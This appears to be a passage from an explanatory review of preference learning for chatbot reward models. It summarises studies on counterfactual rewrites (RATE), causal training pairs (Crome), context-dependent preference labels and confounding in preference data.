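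Peng and colleagues tested this with 36 people recruited online, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms with six features. One group of 12 only compared pairs of mushrooms. A second group also said which mushroom they preferred on each feature, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards for a given number of pairs, especially when few features mattered.

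The second group took longer than the first and found the task harder, but the third group did not take significantly longer than the first or report significantly more frustration. This is odd because the third group had to do everything the second did and more. With only 12 people in each group, chance may explain it. The researchers also gave participants scoring rules and taught them to work out how tasty each mushroom was, so any mistakes came from misapplying the rules rather than from participants misreporting their own tastes.

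A second experiment used flights with eight features and descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4, a language model, identified which features each description mentioned. The method again learned faster than it did from comparisons alone.

Conditional preferences can cause this method to produce wrong labels. Suppose the labeller picks the longer of two answers "because it's longer" and doesn't mention that both are answers. If the developer concluded that it never matters whether a reply is an answer or a refusal, they could turn both replies into refusals and keep the label, which would then be wrong. Peng and colleagues considered letting unmentioned features take any value, but chose a more cautious version that only swaps values between the two examples. This avoids the mistake because swapping an attribute that both replies share changes nothing.

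The questions about single features are a bigger problem, because the labeller has no general preference about length. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have preferences about a feature separately from the object it belongs to, and leave a full analysis of such cases to future work. Like the driving study, their study gets its labels from people but assumes a reward without dependencies.

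### Why text is harder to vary

The weights of two mushrooms in a computer game can be swapped without changing anything else about them. Peng and colleagues warn that swapping a single feature may be difficult with text, and give toxicity as an example.

There is no neutral way to make a reply longer, for example, so the result of a length swap depends on what the developer adds. A longer reply about painkillers might include a warning about alcohol or a second way of stating the dose. A labeller who prefers it may like the warning and not care about length at all. If the developer pads the reply with repetition instead, labellers will probably dislike it.

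Some combinations of attributes are also rare or make little sense. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that few replies are both complete and succinct, because complete replies usually need some elaboration. Some combinations of the nine attributes in the running example have the same problem, such as refusals that include a worked example.

Most researchers now use a language model to write the variations, but the model tends to change things it was told to leave alone.

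### Rewriting a reply twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to cancel out many of these unwanted changes when measuring how much existing reward models respond to an attribute such as length. Comparing the average rewards of long and short replies doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long replies may also be better researched or formatted. Rewriting each reply to change its length should solve this, provided the rewriting changes nothing else.

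One of their tests used film reviews and the irrelevant attribute "starts with a vowel". The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change the opening and leave the rest alone. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. They then had it rewrite the result to start with a vowel again. A reward model gave one review these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
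|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten once | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewritten twice | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the last two gives the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o has tidied both versions. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) compares the once-rewritten and twice-rewritten versions of every reply in a dataset and averages the differences. In this test, its estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while both simpler methods grew less accurate.

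Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typos when it adds a vowel as when it removes one. The second is that the unwanted changes add to the reward separately from everything else, which excludes some conditional preferences. Suppose an apology matters mainly in a short refusal, and GPT-4o deletes apologies whenever it rewrites. Comparing the two rewrites would then measure the effect of length in refusals without apologies, which may differ from its effect in the refusals the chatbot actually writes.

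Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages gave. They conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long replies may mostly be an artefact of how people have measured it. One reward model designed to reduce this bias seemed to improve on its predecessor by less than a comparison of simple averages would give, and may have started to penalise complexity. The experiments used no human labellers, so they show what reward models respond to but not whether people respond in the same way.

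RATE reports an average effect, which can hide a preference that reverses between types of reply. In the earlier length example, a correct reward had a length effect of +1.39 for answers and −1.39 for refusals. If 90% of the replies are answers, the average is 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 1.11. The faulty linear reward added 1.05 for length in every reply, so the two rewards look almost the same on average. The developer could tell them apart by running RATE separately on refusals, where the effect is −1.39 for the correct reward and +1.05 for the faulty one. But the developer would first have to suspect that the length preference depends on whether the reply is an answer or a refusal, because RATE measures the effect of an attribute the developer names and does not search for that attribute's parents.

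The same trick could help with swaps for human labellers. The labeller could compare the shortened refusal with a version that the language model had lengthened again, instead of with the original. Both would then have the same polish. This would not settle what the longer version should contain.

### Training on edited pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses edited replies to train a reward model rather than to evaluate one. Its method, Crome, divides attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine a reply's quality, and spurious ones, such as formatting, which only tend to accompany good replies. Crome adds two kinds of reply pairs to an ordinary set of comparisons.

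For the first kind, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the causal attributes that matter for a question. It then rewrites a reply to be better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred". These pairs resemble swaps, although the edits can affect other attributes too.

The second kind teaches the reward model what to ignore. It takes two replies to the same question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither reply is now of any use, so the pair gets the label "tie", and training pushes their rewards together. The loss for a tie is

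−½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference in reward. It is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3.

Srivastava and colleagues trained three language models, each in a Bradley–Terry version and a version that compares two replies directly. They tested all six on RewardBench and compared them with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

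| RewardBench category | Change from RRM to Crome, in percentage points | Versions that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +1.1 to +5.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Safety | +6.5 to +12.4 | 6 of 6 |
| Reasoning | +1.4 to +10.0 | 6 of 6 |
| Difficult chat | −3.3 to +6.3 | 3 of 6 |
| Ordinary chat | −2.2 to +0.4 | 1 of 6 |

The method helped most where replies are clearly right or wrong, and slightly hurt performance on ordinary chat, where style probably matters more. When the reward model picked the best of several replies, the chosen replies complied with harmful requests less often and did not refuse harmless ones noticeably more often. Leaving out the tie pairs made the reward models less robust.

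Gemini chose the attributes and the direction of each edit, and no person judged the edited pairs, so the method assumes that people would agree with Gemini. If Gemini wrongly rated thorough refusals above short ones, every edited refusal would carry the same wrong label, as if a labeller had made a persistent error. Ties can also be wrong. A reply about painkillers doesn't answer a question about gardening, so the labeller in the running example might well want it to be short, as with a refusal.

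In principle, Crome could learn a preference that reverses. Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical analysis allows pairs of causal attributes to interact in the reward, and shows that a sparse learner could approximately recover such a reward from perfect one-attribute edits. Edits that lengthen both answers and refusals would reveal how length interacts with the type of response. But these edits must be correctly labelled as improvements or not, and for length the correct label depends on whether the response is an answer or a refusal. Crome relies on Gemini already being able to judge this.

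### Labels that reverse with the stated purpose

The closest match to a conditional preference table is a dataset that Pitis and colleagues built for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. Each item has a request, two replies, and two descriptions of what the user wants. The first reply is better under one description and the second under the other. For example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the second if it is for a business competition.

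This has the form of a conditional preference table with two entries, with the stated purpose as the parent, and each item is a conflict pair by design. The match isn't exact because the replies differ in more than one way and the purpose is not a feature of the reply.

GPT-4 Turbo generated the whole dataset, including the labels. The dataset contains 10,167 paired items for training and 1,000 for testing. Pitis and colleagues had people judge 100 comparisons of each type without seeing the labels, and their judgments almost always agreed with the labels. The table shows how often different judges matched the labels.

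| Judge | No description | One-sentence criterion | Longer scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before extra training | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Same model after training on reversals | 51% | 98.5% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| People | not tested | 97% | 95% |

The first column is close to 50% because neither reply is better until the user's purpose is known. Part of the improvement from training on reversals arises because the test data was made the same way as the training data. On a separate dataset with different instructions for the same request, training on reversals raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

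In a harder test, the models were told to prefer bad replies, which should have reversed nearly every label. On one set of real chatbot conversations, the newly trained model still chose the originally preferred reply 52% of the time. It had learned to follow plausible purposes much better than the instruction to prefer bad replies.

Pitis and colleagues also prove that the total error in the reward is at most the error the model would make given the correct purpose, plus an error from inferring the purpose wrongly. For example, suppose doctors prefer technical wording 80% of the time and other people prefer plain wording 80% of the time, which correspond to reward gaps of 1.39 in opposite directions. If the model has learned both gaps correctly but assigns a 20% chance that a user who is not a doctor is one, its expected gap in favour of plain wording is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83. The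 error of 0.56 comes entirely from the uncertainty about the user, and the model predicts a 70% preference for plain wording instead of 80%.

They also tried inferring a user's profile from past choices. With no profile, the reward model agreed with a simulated user 53% of the time. A profile that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from 32 of the user's choices raised this to 76%, close to the 80% with the true profile. This comes nearer to discovering a condition than the other methods do, but GPT-4 Turbo infers a general description of the user and doesn't test which attribute makes a particular preference reverse.

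### When a learned reward generalises

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain these difficulties in terms of cause and effect. A developer wants to know what labellers would choose if a reply were different, but the data only contain choices between the replies they saw. Four assumptions are enough to infer the hypothetical choices from the observed ones.

| Assumption | Meaning | How chatbot data could violate it |
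|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the labeller would make for that prompt and pair | The choice also depends on the replies the labeller saw just before |
| No confounding | Nothing about the labeller affects both what they see and what they prefer | Labellers write their own prompts |
| Sufficient features | The features the model uses capture everything that affects the reward | The features omit whether the person asking sounds frightened |
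| Positivity | Every combination of features can occur | The chatbot never writes long refusals |

Confounding can create a dependency that no labeller has. Suppose one group of people asks routine questions, which the chatbot answers, and always prefers long replies. A second group asks risky questions, which the chatbot declines, and always prefers short replies. In the combined data, people appear to prefer long answers and short refusals, as the labeller in the running example does. Yet the first group would still prefer a long reply if the chatbot declined one of their questions. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would expose the mistake.

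Prompt features can also be parents. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which should be higher in a summary than in creative writing. If the ideal conciseness is 8 out of 10 for a summary and 4 for a story, a reply at 7 is better than a reply at 4 for the summary but worse for the story. A reward model could leave out a prompt feature that adds the same amount to every reply's reward, but they think prompt features rarely have such simple effects.

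In formal terms, the missing long refusals violate positivity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this problem with UltraFeedback, a large set of chatbot replies rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. They calculated labels by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters. They then trained reward models on subsets of the data with stronger or weaker correlations between the two ratings.

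| Correlation in training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tested the model on similar data would not notice a problem. The last column shows that the models increasingly failed to separate the two attributes. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is probably the most realistic.

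A second experiment combined confounding with missing data. It used a well-known dataset in which labellers judge some prompts for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and added artificial labels for each prompt under the other standard. The reward models received the applicable standard as an input. When the training data contained only the original combinations of prompt type and standard, every model scored just under 55% on the new combinations. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of the missing combinations. It rose further when the model had a separate output for each standard, and further still when training removed information about the standard from the shared features.

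Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model can help only to a limited extent. They recommend that developers control the features of the replies they collect preferences about, as a swap does. CP-net learners also choose which combinations of features to compare, so the chatbot doesn't need to have produced those combinations. But the developer still has to be able to write sensible replies for each one.

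### Reward models and CP-nets

A brief search of one preprint archive found no reward model trained through CP-net elicitation. The closest result was *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), which breaks an overall preference score into interpretable features and uses a language model to rate each reply on them. These preference models were better than conventional ones at picking the best of several replies, although the judge was another language model, Claude 2, rather than people. The paper also proposes using language models to discover the features. That would help a developer list attributes, but not determine which attributes depend on which. The search was too narrow to rule out work that combines CP-nets with reward models under another name or in another archive.
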